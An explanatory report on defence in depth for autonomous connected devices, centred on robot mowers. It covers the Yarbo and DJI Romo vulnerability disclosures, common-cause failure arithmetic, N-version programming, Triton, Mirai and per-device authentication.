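# Layered Safeguards Against Autonomous IoT Devices Going Rogue

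## What it means for a connected device to go rogue

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that connect to a network, such as thermostats, door locks, cameras, cars and farm machinery. Some are now autonomous, meaning that they sense, decide and act without a person approving each action. Examples include robot mowers and heating controllers that learn when a household wakes. Because these devices move, cut, heat or lock things, a software error can hurt someone, and because they are on a network, a stranger far away may be able to take control of them. The usual engineering and legal answer is to layer several safeguards around each device, so that people can still see what it does, correct it and stop it when one safeguard fails.

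### The parts of a robot mower, and who oversees it

*Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019) describes an everyday object as joining the IoT when it has a network connection, sensors, some computing ability and actuators, which are the parts that act on the physical world. A robot mower has all of these. The typical mower described here is a composite of models on sale in 2026. Its sensors are a camera and a lift sensor, which detects when the wheels leave the ground. Its decision software is a route planner that the maker trained on many gardens and that keeps adjusting to this one. Its actuators are the wheel motors and the blades. The owner controls it from a phone app, which reaches the mower through the maker's cloud service, a set of servers that the maker runs. The maker sends new firmware, the built-in software that runs the device, over the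 same link.

Real machines differ in ways that can affect safety. *Segway Navimow X430 Review* (Davis, 2026) tests a mower with two spinning blades and front and side cameras. It uses both satellite signals and an internet connection to locate itself with centimetre accuracy. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that a Yarbo model weighs over 200 pounds and connects by both Wi-Fi and 4G. Switching off the home router therefore may not disconnect it.

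The mower runs two control loops at once. In the fast loop, the camera supplies pictures, the planner picks the next stretch of grass, the motors drive the mower, and new pictures show the result, all without anyone's approval. The slow loop runs through the cloud. When the owner taps "return to dock", the app sends a message to the maker's server, which passes it to the mower, even if the owner is standing ten metres away. Loke points out that a hacker may also control whatever the owner can control over the internet. He also explains that makers keep the update channel open for years because devices stay in service for a long time and errors found during that time need fixing.

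Whether a mower really "decides" anything is open to dispute. An older policy paper, *Managing Risk for the Internet of Things*, puts the word in quotation marks and calls machine thinking largely an illusion. The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, classes these mowers as AI systems because they navigate by themselves. The dispute matters little here because, either way, no person approves each action.

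Oversight is the ability of responsible people to see what a device does, correct it and stop it. For the mower, those people are mainly the owner and the maker. The owner can watch the machine through the window and in the app, redraw the boundary of the lawn, and press the red button on top to stop it, but is badly placed to repair its software. The maker can see diagnostic data and rewrite the firmware, but is badly placed to stop the mower. Loke adds that owners without technical skills may not know how a connected device affects their security, and may feel they have lost control of it.

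### Four ways to leave the lawn

A rogue device acts outside its authorised purpose in a way that the people responsible for it have not approved and may be unable to stop. The definition doesn't require malice. Whether a mower has gone rogue depends on where it drives, whether its blades turn, what it does on the network, and whether anyone responsible agreed to that. Not every breakdown is rogue behaviour; a mower with a flat battery in the middle of the lawn is only a nuisance.

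**An outsider commands it.** This is the best-documented case because of the flaws found in Yarbo's robots. *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes one way an outsider could send the robots commands. Commands went through a broker, a server that sorts messages by topic, and each robot had its own command topic. The phone app contained a broker password shared by every user and robot, which anyone could extract by unpacking the app. With that password, an outsider could read status messages from the whole fleet, find a robot's serial number in them, and publish commands to that robot. The cloud service did not check whether the sender was authorized to control it.

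Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, documented another way in. His disclosure notice, AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), describes a hidden remote-login service that gave full administrator rights, survived a factory reset, and could not be switched off in the settings. Logging in required a password, but *CVE-2026-7414* (2026), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records that the administrator credentials were identical on every device running that firmware. According to Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*, Makris mapped more than 11,000 robots and, from nearly 6,000 miles away, drove one onto the chest of a reporter for The Verge.

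That demonstration was tamer than its headlines suggested. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, the reporter, Hollister (2026), writes that the blades were off and the machine ran in reverse so that its treads would reach him first. The owner had also given permission, so on a strict reading this mower was not rogue. A better example is the mower Makris took over earlier, while Hollister watched by video. It was halfway through mowing a field in upstate New York, and Hollister mentions no permission from its owner.

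By the definition of oversight, the Yarbo design gave owners too little ability to see, correct or stop what the device did. Yarbo (2026) conceded in a public statement that some support functions had not given users "sufficient visibility or control". Information Age's *Hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world* reports that if an owner changed the administrator password, the next firmware update undid the change. Makris says that a remote command can release the emergency stop after someone has pressed it. This claim is the most alarming of the three but has the weakest support, since the test Hollister describes did not involve the button.

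*Managing Risk for the Internet of Things* argues that most hacks of consumer devices amount to pranks, and that a vulnerability becomes a serious risk only if the device does something critical or an attacker can reach a great many devices at once. It describes such mass hacking as very improbable, but Yarbo's shared password made it much less difficult. The paper also notes that a vulnerability is not an attack, and CISA knew of no public exploitation of these flaws when it published in June 2026. The evidence so far does not show that a malicious outsider has done what these flaws allow.

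The weakness is not limited to one firm or to mowers. Olivier (2026), in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*, reports that researchers found 14 flaws in the services of the mower maker Mammotion, some of which allowed remote control of a machine. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) covers an undisclosed remote-access service in Unitree's robot dogs. According to the article, Makris and a colleague could not firmly classify the service as either deliberate surveillance or sloppy programming.

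A mower can also be rogue while it cuts the grass exactly as its owner wants. An outsider can add its computer to a botnet, a set of hijacked devices under common control, such as Kimwolf, and use it to send attack traffic without anyone in the garden noticing.

It is harder to decide whose approval counts. Suppose one of the maker's own engineers logs in through a hidden service and drives the mower around to test a motor. The maker has approved this, but the owner has never heard of it. It is sensible to divide the authority between them. The maker may decide which firmware it offers, but the owner should decide where the mower drives on their land and when its blades turn. An engineer who drives the mower or runs its blades without the owner's agreement is, for this purpose, an outsider, even with the maker's approval.

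**A fault can make a mower do the same damage without an intruder.** *Mova LiDAX Pro 800 Review* (Davis, 2026) calls the tested mower's poor object avoidance a possible safety hazard, even though the mower has a camera, a bumper and a LiDAR unit, which measures distance with laser light. If the composite mower's lift sensor stuck in the position that means "wheels on the ground", the blades would keep turning when a child tipped the machine up to look underneath.

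Faults need separate treatment from hijackings because the remedies differ. A stronger password does not help when a switch sticks. A second lift sensor does, because two switches seldom stick at the same time, but it helps against a hijacker only if no remote command can disable both sensors. Unlike a fault, an attacker will also look for a way around the protection.

**Its own rules take it outside its purpose.** Here every part works and nobody has broken in. Suppose the mower's route planner scores each route by the area cut per battery charge, and every stop for an obstacle lowers the score. The camera detects fewer obstacles in poor light, so the planner gradually shifts more of the mowing to dusk, when hedgehogs are out and the children are still on the grass. The scoring produced this behaviour without anyone programming the mower to work when it sees least. The owner authorised the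 mower to cut the lawn, and assumed without saying so that it would do this when it could see.

This example is constructed, unlike the Yarbo hijackings, but engineers have deliberately worked towards devices that set more of their own rules. In *A Cognitive Policy Framework for next-Generation Distributed Federated Systems*, Bertino, Calo and colleagues (2017) proposed "generative policies" as a more flexible way to manage groups of devices where communications may be fragmented. A year later, much the same group asked how to keep self-managing military systems from turning malignant, in *How to prevent Skynet from forming* (Calo, Verma and colleagues, 2018). The line between a bad rule and a fault is not always clear. Poor obstacle avoidance can come from a broken camera or from recognition software that runs exactly as its maker trained it but isn't good enough. The danger to a person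 in the grass is the same either way, but fixing the camera means replacing a part, while fixing the software means retraining it on every mower sold.

**Its maker has closed and nobody can correct it.** A bankrupt maker has no staff, working servers or means to install software on machines in other people's gardens. Yarbo needed all three for each repair it made after accepting Makris's findings. By its own account, the company disabled the diagnostic connections, reset the administrator passwords and prepared new firmware, which owners could receive only by connecting their robots to the internet. In a later update, it says that each device now has its own credentials and that users can command only machines they own or have permission to use.

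### Is an abandoned mower rogue?

The abandoned mower has not yet gone rogue by the definition, because it still cuts the lawn its owner told it to cut, and the owner can still watch it and press the button. But the owner has lost most of the ability to correct it, so "unsupervised" is a more accurate description than "rogue", and "uncorrectable" is more accurate than either.

A machine has not gone rogue just because nobody can correct it. If that were enough, every robot still running after its manufacturer has closed would count, including an old mower with no network link that has followed the same buried boundary wire for fifteen years and is no more dangerous than before.

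The objection gets stronger once the surroundings change. The owner might dig a pond, and the mower might follow its old route into the water because its map of the garden is on a server that no longer responds. A stranger might register the maker's expired domain name and send instructions to mowers that still connect to it. The house might change hands, leaving the mower on a schedule that nobody living there ever approved. These mowers are rogue because of an outdated rule, a hijacking or an expired authorisation. The maker's closure didn't cause these failures, but it removed the people who could have corrected them. It can also close one route of attack, since a cloud service that has shut down can't relay commands from anyone. On balance, though, a maker's disappearance makes repairable failures permanent, which is reason enough to plan for it.

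### Two things that are not rogue behaviour

Network administrators use "rogue device" to mean equipment that somebody has attached to a network without authorisation, such as a private Wi-Fi router under an office desk. The label doesn't depend on how the device behaves, so a robotic mower that a school caretaker connects without telling the IT department is rogue in this sense even if it works perfectly. In this report, "rogue" refers to a device's behaviour and would apply to a properly registered mower that drives at people.

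The other case is a device that carries out a harmful order from someone entitled to give it. If the owner deliberately sends the mower through a neighbour's tulips, oversight has worked, because the mower did what the person responsible for it chose, and he is to blame for the damage. But the mower may be unable to distinguish his order from a hijacker's if its cloud service accepts anyone with a shared password, as Yarbo's did. Checking the sender's identity would block the hijacker but not the owner, while a fixed limit on where the mower may drive could protect the tulips from both.

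### The kinds of layer

A layer is one protection that can block, detect, stop or deter rogue behaviour. Adding layers helps most when the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. The main kinds answer different questions about the mower:

- Proof of identity and software covers who is giving orders and what is running on the machine: did this command come from the owner, and is this the firmware the maker released?
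- Limits on the single device hold whoever gives the order: may the blades turn while the wheels are off the ground?
- Limits on groups of devices deal with harm that no one machine could do alone: what happens to the local grid if every mower in town starts charging in the same minute?
- Network controls watch and restrict a device's connections: why is a lawn mower contacting a server that has nothing to do with mowing?
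- Means of stopping and restoring apply once something has gone wrong: can a person in the garden halt the blades for good, and will the mower restart with clean software?
- Legal duties fall on the companies that make and sell the machine: who must keep the mower's software in repair, for how many years, and who answers for it if they don't?

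## Why layers are combined and why they fail together

Engineers call the layering of protections defence in depth. If an outsider gets hold of a mower's password, something else should still stop the blades. The case for building devices this way rests on four premises:

1. Any single layer can fail.
2. The layers fail largely independently of one another.
3. One surviving layer is enough to preserve oversight.
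4. The added layers do not create more failures than they prevent.

If all four hold, extra layers are well worth adding. But each can be disputed, and the second, on which the arithmetic depends, is seldom true as stated.

### Why not build one good layer?

Even simple mechanical safeguards can fail. A pressure relief valve in a chemical plant is little more than a spring and a disc that lifts when the pressure gets too high. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) cites company studies in which the relief valve itself failed between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 time in 50. (LOPA, or layer of protection analysis, is a method for counting a plant's safeguards, and Bridges and Dowell are two of its originators.) Workers close the ordinary shut-off valves on either side of the relief valve for maintenance, and it can't work while either one is closed.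 These shut-off valves had a 1 to 4% chance of being shut by mistake, even with tags showing that they should be open. The committee that wrote the industry's guidelines therefore told sites to assume that the whole arrangement fails one time in ten until they could prove a lower error rate or install something more reliable.

Software reliability is even harder to verify. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical programs need. The acceptable failure rate is so low that testers would have to run the program for an impractically long time to confirm it.

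The doubter is right that a maker might do more good by spending money on the first layer than on a poor fourth one. But a maker who relies on one layer needs to know that it is good enough, and the relief valves' owners did not know whether their valves were.

### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose the mower has four layers, and each fails one time in ten when it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Combining four mediocre protections would then give a level of reliability that nobody knows how to achieve with one.

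Independence has an exact meaning here. As Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, defines it, two failures are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The general formula does not assume this:

P(all four fail) = P(F1) × P(F2 | F1) × P(F3 | F1, F2) × P(F4 | F1, F2, F3)

F1 means that layer 1 fails, and the vertical bar means "given that". So the second term is the probability that layer 2 fails when layer 1 has failed.

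A mower might have four layers, the first three of which run through the maker's cloud service: a check on who may send commands, a monitor for odd behaviour, and a remote stop. The fourth is a bumper whose switch cuts power to the motors directly, without software. The sender check fails 10% of the time. An intruder who defeats it is already inside the cloud, so the monitor might then fail 50% of the time, and the remote stop 80% of the time once the check and monitor have both failed. The bumper doesn't depend on the cloud, so it still fails 10% of the time. The chance of losing all four is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.004, or 1 in 250, which is forty times higher than in the first calculation. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with each layer failing 10% of the time when tested alone, so testing the layers separately would not reveal the problem.

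In practice nobody knows all those conditional probabilities. Rausand describes the most common shortcut, the beta-factor model, which needs only one extra number. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others, and the model assumes that a shared cause defeats every component at once. If beta is 10%, then one tenth of each layer's 10% failure rate, or 1%, is a failure of all four together. The remaining 9% is independent, so the chance of all four layers failing separately is 0.09⁴, or about 0.00007. In total, all four of the mower's layers fail slightly more than 1 time in 100, about a hundred times as often as the simple multiplication suggested.

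The same calculation for other numbers of layers, each still failing one time in ten, gives these chances that all of them fail:

| Number of layers | No shared causes | Beta of 1% | Beta of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 100 |

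With a beta of 10%, the fourth and fifth layers add almost no protection. Lowering beta to 1% makes the four-layer mower about nine times safer, which no number of extra layers could do at a beta of 10%.

A beta of 10% is the top of the range for industrial equipment. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating beta, on matters such as physical separation, variety of design and staff training. According to Rausand, it yields values from 1 to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that act on the plant, and from 0.5 to 5% for the logic that connects them. Estimates for software are less reliable because there is little operating experience to base them on. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) tries to work around this gap for digital control systems. A consumer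 device that runs three of its four layers through one cloud account could easily have a beta well above 10%, but that is a guess.

The model is also crude. It assumes a shared cause defeats either one layer or all of them, whereas a cloud outage would disable three of the mower's layers and leave the bumper working. The table is best read as a warning against relying on the multiplication, not as a prediction of how often mowers will fail.

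### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One way to seek independence is N-version programming, in which several teams separately write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. The method is fully effective only if the teams make mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

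Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and 27 did. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more test cases and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

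Individually, the programs were very good. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

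Most of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification asked for the angles themselves. This is mathematically correct, but it fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Every common fault found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so attending the same classes does not explain the mistakes. People make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

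The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of working experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

The published counts show that using separate versions still reduces failures. A single program picked at random from the 27 fails on average on about 700 tests in a million. If three are picked at random and decide by majority vote, two or more of them fail together on about 37 tests in a million, so voting cuts failures roughly nineteenfold. If the programs failed independently, the figure would be about one in a million, so anyone who calculated it by multiplying the individual failure rates would have underestimated it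 by a factor of more than thirty.

The six flawless programs also show why it is hard to rely on one good layer. A buyer could not have identified them from the acceptance tests, because all 27 programs had passed their 200 tests, including the one that later failed 9,656 times. If the buyer could have picked one of the six, a vote would have been unnecessary.

Cost used to be the main obstacle to the method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program, now that language models write code cheaply. But ten versions from one model in effect have a single author, which, given the results from the 27 students, is a reason to expect more shared mistakes.

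### What a mower's layers have in common

A mower's layers do different jobs, so their designers are less likely to share a misunderstanding about angles, but the layers are much more likely to share parts. Rausand splits a common-cause failure into a root cause, which explains why one component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected the others. He writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities: the same hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location.

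Safeguards can fail together because they are in the same place, which is easy to overlook. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, with separate pumps, separate fluid reservoirs and differently designed power sources. Aviation engineers considered a triple failure impossible, so nobody trained pilots for one. In 1989 a DC-10's tail engine burst in flight, and the debris disabled all three systems.

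Different designs can also share a weakness that a parts list would not show. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a manual from the UN's nuclear agency, mentions the backup water supply at the Surry nuclear plant in the United States. Two of its pumps had electric motors and the third ran on a steam turbine, presumably so that a loss of electricity could not stop all three. Analysts found that steam could collect in all three pump lines and stop the flow of water, regardless of how the pumps were powered. The manual adds that most of the plant risk studies completed by then had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to the frequency of core damage, and it warns about components that look different but contain identical parts.

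A connected mower gives common causes plenty of room. The typical arrangement looks like this:

| What the layers share | Layers that rely on it | One event that can defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| The main chip | Checks on who sends commands, software limits on blades and boundaries, monitoring on the device | A flaw in the chip, or a crash of the program running on it |
| The maker's signing key, a secret code that marks firmware as genuine | The firmware check on every mower, and any safety limit that new firmware can rewrite | Theft of the key |
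| The owner's cloud account | The app, alerts, the remote stop | A stolen password |
| The vendor | Firmware, cloud service, security repairs | A bad update, or bankruptcy |
| The network link | Alerts, updates, the remote stop | A lost or jammed signal |

Attestation, in which a device sends signed evidence of the software it is running, will pass malicious firmware if a thief has signed it with the maker's real key, so it is not the separate check it seems to be. The remote stop appears in two rows, and most owners would think of it first in an emergency.

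Sharing across devices makes this worse. Yarbo's shared administrator password was a coupling factor between robots in thousands of gardens. A second Yarbo robot, kept as a backup, would have given its owner no protection against someone who knew the password.

### Counting only the layers that count

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can prevent an accident by itself, regardless of what started the accident or what the other layers do. AIChE lists seven core attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst estimates how often the initiating event happens and multiplies that frequency by the failure probabilities of the layers that qualify. Safeguards that don't qualify may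 still be useful, but the analyst leaves them out of the calculation.

According to Bridges and colleagues, two control loops in a plant count separately only if they have their own sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. They may share only the backplane, the board that the cards plug into. Engineers sometimes evade this rule by describing one safety system as two, which makes the calculated risk look lower even though both halves still depend on the same processor. The rule also applies to people. A work team counts once per accident scenario, however many tasks its members have, and an operator's response to an alarm counts only if the site has tested and documented it.

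For the four-layer mower, the initiating event might be an outsider getting into the cloud service, say once in ten years. The sender check, the monitor and the remote stop all depend on that service, so none of them counts as an independent layer against this event. That leaves the bumper, which fails one time in ten, so the intruder would get past the safeguards once in a hundred years. The lift sensor doesn't help either, because a hijacked mower can drive at a person with all its wheels on the grass. Multiplying the failure probabilities of all four layers would wrongly give a figure of once in 100,000 years.

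The owner may watch the lawn from the window, read the alerts on her phone and press the red button, but these three safeguards amount to a single layer because they all fail when she is asleep.

*Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues, using the example of a long-distance gas pipeline, that treating partly dependent layers as independent is too optimistic and giving them no credit is too pessimistic. It instead diagrams how each layer can fail, marks the parts the layers share, and calculates the risk from those diagrams. This method is better when someone has the data and the time. A mower maker often has neither, and the strict rule of giving partly dependent layers no credit at least errs towards caution.

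### Attackers choose their route

All of the arithmetic so far treats failure as a matter of chance. An attacker changes it in three ways.

The first is selection, because an attacker can choose the weakest route. Suppose there are ten routes by which a command can reach the mower's motors. Nine of them pass through layers that fail together 1 time in 10,000, and the tenth is a forgotten maintenance login with a single layer that fails 1 time in 10. Faults spread evenly across the routes get through about 1 time in 100, because nine tenths of them meet the nine well-defended routes. An attacker who knows about the maintenance login uses it and gets through 1 time in 10, and adding another layer to the other nine routes would not change that. In general, the probability that a random fault gets through is the average of the routes' failure probabilities, weighted by how often faults take each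 route, while the probability for a well-informed attacker is the largest of them.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65%. If the weakness is a design flaw, that probability matters little after the first success, because the same method works on every mower with the flaw.

Finally, an attacker can make failures coincide. When a bumper switch sticks by chance, the owner will probably notice and repair it before anything else breaks, but an intruder who disables one layer can hide the failure until he has disabled the next.

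The best-known attack on a safety layer happened at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. Such plants have a safety system, separate from the ordinary controls, that is used only to shut the process down when conditions become dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how intruders moved through the company's office and plant networks to the safety controllers and installed malicious software, now known as Triton, that gave them complete remote control. The US government attributes the software to a Russian state research institute. According to a Justice Department statement quoted in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*, Triton was designed to prevent the plant's safety systems from working.

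The attack didn't get that far. Bugs in Triton caused an anomaly, several of the controllers detected it, and the plant automatically entered a safe state, the condition that equipment should enter when control is lost. The layer under attack worked, but only because the attackers had made mistakes. It had a separate function from the ordinary controls, but both could be reached through the networks. The FBI's recommendations include isolating the networks of safety systems and regularly checking the physical keys that permit changes to those systems. Both measures restore some of the missing independence.

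### Is one surviving layer enough?

Triton also bears on the third premise. The plant shut down in June and again in August. According to a press article reposted by InfoSec News, the owners attributed the first shutdown to a mechanical glitch and called in investigators only after the second. So in June a layer had survived and worked, but the people in charge still did not know that someone else had access to their safety system. They could stop the plant, but they could not see or correct what was wrong with it.

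Oversight as defined here needs all three abilities, and few layers provide more than one. If only the mower's monitor still works, the owner gets an accurate alert about a machine she can't stop. If only the bumper still works, the mower stops when it hits someone's leg and starts again when the leg moves, unless the designer has made it wait for a person to restart it.

A single well-chosen surviving layer can keep the device harmless while people find out what has happened. This claim is weaker than the premise, and it means the last layer standing should be one that brings the device to a safe state and holds it there. The petrochemical plant's first shutdown gave its owners two months, but they did not know they needed the time. According to the FBI, the intruders came back even after August and broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

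### Protection that does harm

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards might make the sites less secure, for three reasons. An added component can introduce a new way for the whole system to fail (common-mode error). People who know that others are on watch may do less themselves (social shirking). And an organisation that feels better protected may take greater risks (overcompensation).

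Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* repeats two of his examples of the first reason. Two extra engines make it less likely that an aircraft loses all its power, but they double the number of engines that could explode and bring it down. Extra bodyguards make it more likely that one of them is an infiltrator.

A small calculation shows how this limits the number of useful layers. Suppose the layers are independent and each fails one time in ten, as before, but each also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the accident itself. With two layers, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.002, or 1.2%. With three it falls to 0.4%, but with four it rises to 0.41%, and with five to about 0.5%. From the fourth layer on, each added layer causes more accidents than it prevents.

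Sagan's article drew two replies in the same issue of the journal. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) argued that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security and that planners should instead analyse the risks of an attack. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed with Sagan that guards, unlike spare parts, affect one another's performance, and thought the problem arises wherever someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Because the simulation was built from the hypotheses, it can show that the mechanism is coherent but not how often real guards behave that way.

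For connected devices, the first reason carries over most directly, since every added layer adds hardware or software that can break. Knight and Leveson make the same point about redundancy in general in a footnote to the paper on their experiment. The other two reasons apply wherever people are involved, as they usually are. An owner may ignore an odd alert because she assumes the maker is watching the fleet, while the maker's staff assume an owner would call if her mower misbehaved. Parents who have read about the mower's camera and bumper may let their children play on the lawn while it runs.

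False alarms can also create danger. Bridges and colleagues complain that companies install unnecessary automatic shutdown functions, which then halt the plant for no reason. Restarting a plant carries its own risk of accidents. If an oversensitive sensor stops a mower every ten minutes, the owner learns to tape the sensor down.

The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage is the largest recent case of a protective product causing the damage itself. CrowdStrike's security software runs in the innermost part of the operating system to watch for signs of intrusion, and an error there can crash the whole computer. On 19 July, the company sent out a faulty update to the data the software uses to recognise attacks. Windows computers that received it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Within hours, the crashes disrupted flights, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update the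 same morning, but computers that couldn't finish starting up couldn't download a fix, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

No attacker was involved. The affected computers shared a vendor, an update channel and an operating system, and the update did not crash Apple or Linux machines running the same company's product. Customers had bought the software as an extra layer, and it probably did stop intrusions for most of them on other days. One day's failure isn't enough to judge whether the software was worth having over several years.

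The fourth premise therefore has to be judged separately for each layer, by the worst that layer could do. A bumper switch wired to cut the motors' power can fail to act or leave the mower standing in the middle of the lawn. A security program that controls the whole machine, and that the maker can change overnight on every mower it has sold, could stop or start them all at once. The program may well be worth installing, but it needs a much stronger justification than the switch.

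## Proving a device's identity and software

A robot mower takes commands over a network and runs software that its maker can replace remotely. The owner needs to know that each command comes from someone entitled to give it, and that the mower is running the software its maker released. Engineers divide this into four properties. Authentication establishes who sent a message. Authorisation determines what the sender may do, such as starting this mower's blades but not the neighbour's. Integrity means that nobody has altered the software since the maker released it. Attestation proves the software's integrity to another party, such as the maker's server. A product can be strong in one of these properties and lack another entirely.

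### Mirai and the factory password

Authentication fails most simply when many devices share the same password. Mirai, a program that hijacked connected devices in 2016, spread by guessing such passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs how it worked from its published source code and seven months of network measurements. An infected device contacted random internet addresses in search of Telnet, an old remote-login service. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62 that included factory logins for consumer routers and other devices. If a pair worked, a separate program logged in and installed Mirai.

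Infected devices kept scanning, so they could try the same camera repeatedly. If the camera's factory login was on the list of 62, and each visit tried ten different, equally likely logins, one visit succeeded with a probability of 10/62, or about 16%. After ten visits, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 1 − (52/62)¹⁰, or about 83%.

Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The botnet then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, with a peak of about 600,000. Most were devices such as video recorders, cameras and routers. Together they sent more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second to the website Krebs on Security, in one of the largest attacks on record at the time. Antonakakis and colleagues found that a few manufacturers' design decisions strongly influenced which devices joined the botnet.

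A password that thousands of devices share doesn't identify anybody, even though the login check on these devices worked as intended by matching the password entered against the stored one. Some governments have since banned such passwords, and a better technical solution is to give each device its own secret.

### A separate key for every machine

In the factory, a chip inside the mower generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key never leaves the chip. The mower can use it to produce digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check but nobody can forge without the private key. The maker then issues a certificate, a small file that links the public key to the mower's serial number and carries the maker's signature.

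When the mower connects, the cloud service sends it a random number. The mower signs the number and returns the signature with its certificate. The service checks the maker's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key inside it to check the mower's signature on the number. The number is different each time, so an attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier exchange. The mower has to check the server in the same way, or it might accept commands from an impostor. A thief who extracts the key from one mower's chip can impersonate only that mower, whereas Yarbo's shared password gave access to the whole fleet.

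Yarbo says each of its robots now has its own credentials of this kind, using a certificate to obtain a login that soon expires. An earlier statement from the company promised administrator passwords "dynamically derived based on device identity" but did not explain how they would be derived. If the password depends only on the serial number, anyone who learns the formula can calculate it. If the formula also uses a master secret, that secret is a new shared password for the fleet, although the maker can keep it off the robots.

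### The DJI Romo: a valid login without limits

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted a security token, a digital key meant to prove that he owned his vacuum, but the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

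*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Digitpatrox's repost of a report in The Verge, gives the fullest account of what others witnessed. In a live demonstration, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. When the reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, he correctly found that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and he retrieved an accurate floor plan of the home.

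He could not drive that vacuum or use its camera and microphone, because DJI had already restricted this access. Azdoufal says he had tested both remote control and live video earlier with a friend. The access to thousands of households' data is well established, but the evidence for control of strangers' vacuums is mainly his own account. Lichtenberg's article does not make this distinction. DJI conceded a "theoretical potential" for outsiders to watch live video, and said that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with a handful of possible exceptions.

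Authentication mostly worked here, but authorisation failed. The token was genuine, and DJI called the flaw "a backend permission validation issue". Kumari, in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access*, likewise attributes the flaw to what the server allowed after a valid login. DJI's vacuums, like Yarbo's mowers, send their messages through a broker that sorts them by topic. According to DroneXL (2026), the broker had no access controls for individual topics, so any logged-in user could subscribe to a wildcard that covered every device. The missing check was whether the account behind the token owned the device that the topic belonged to.

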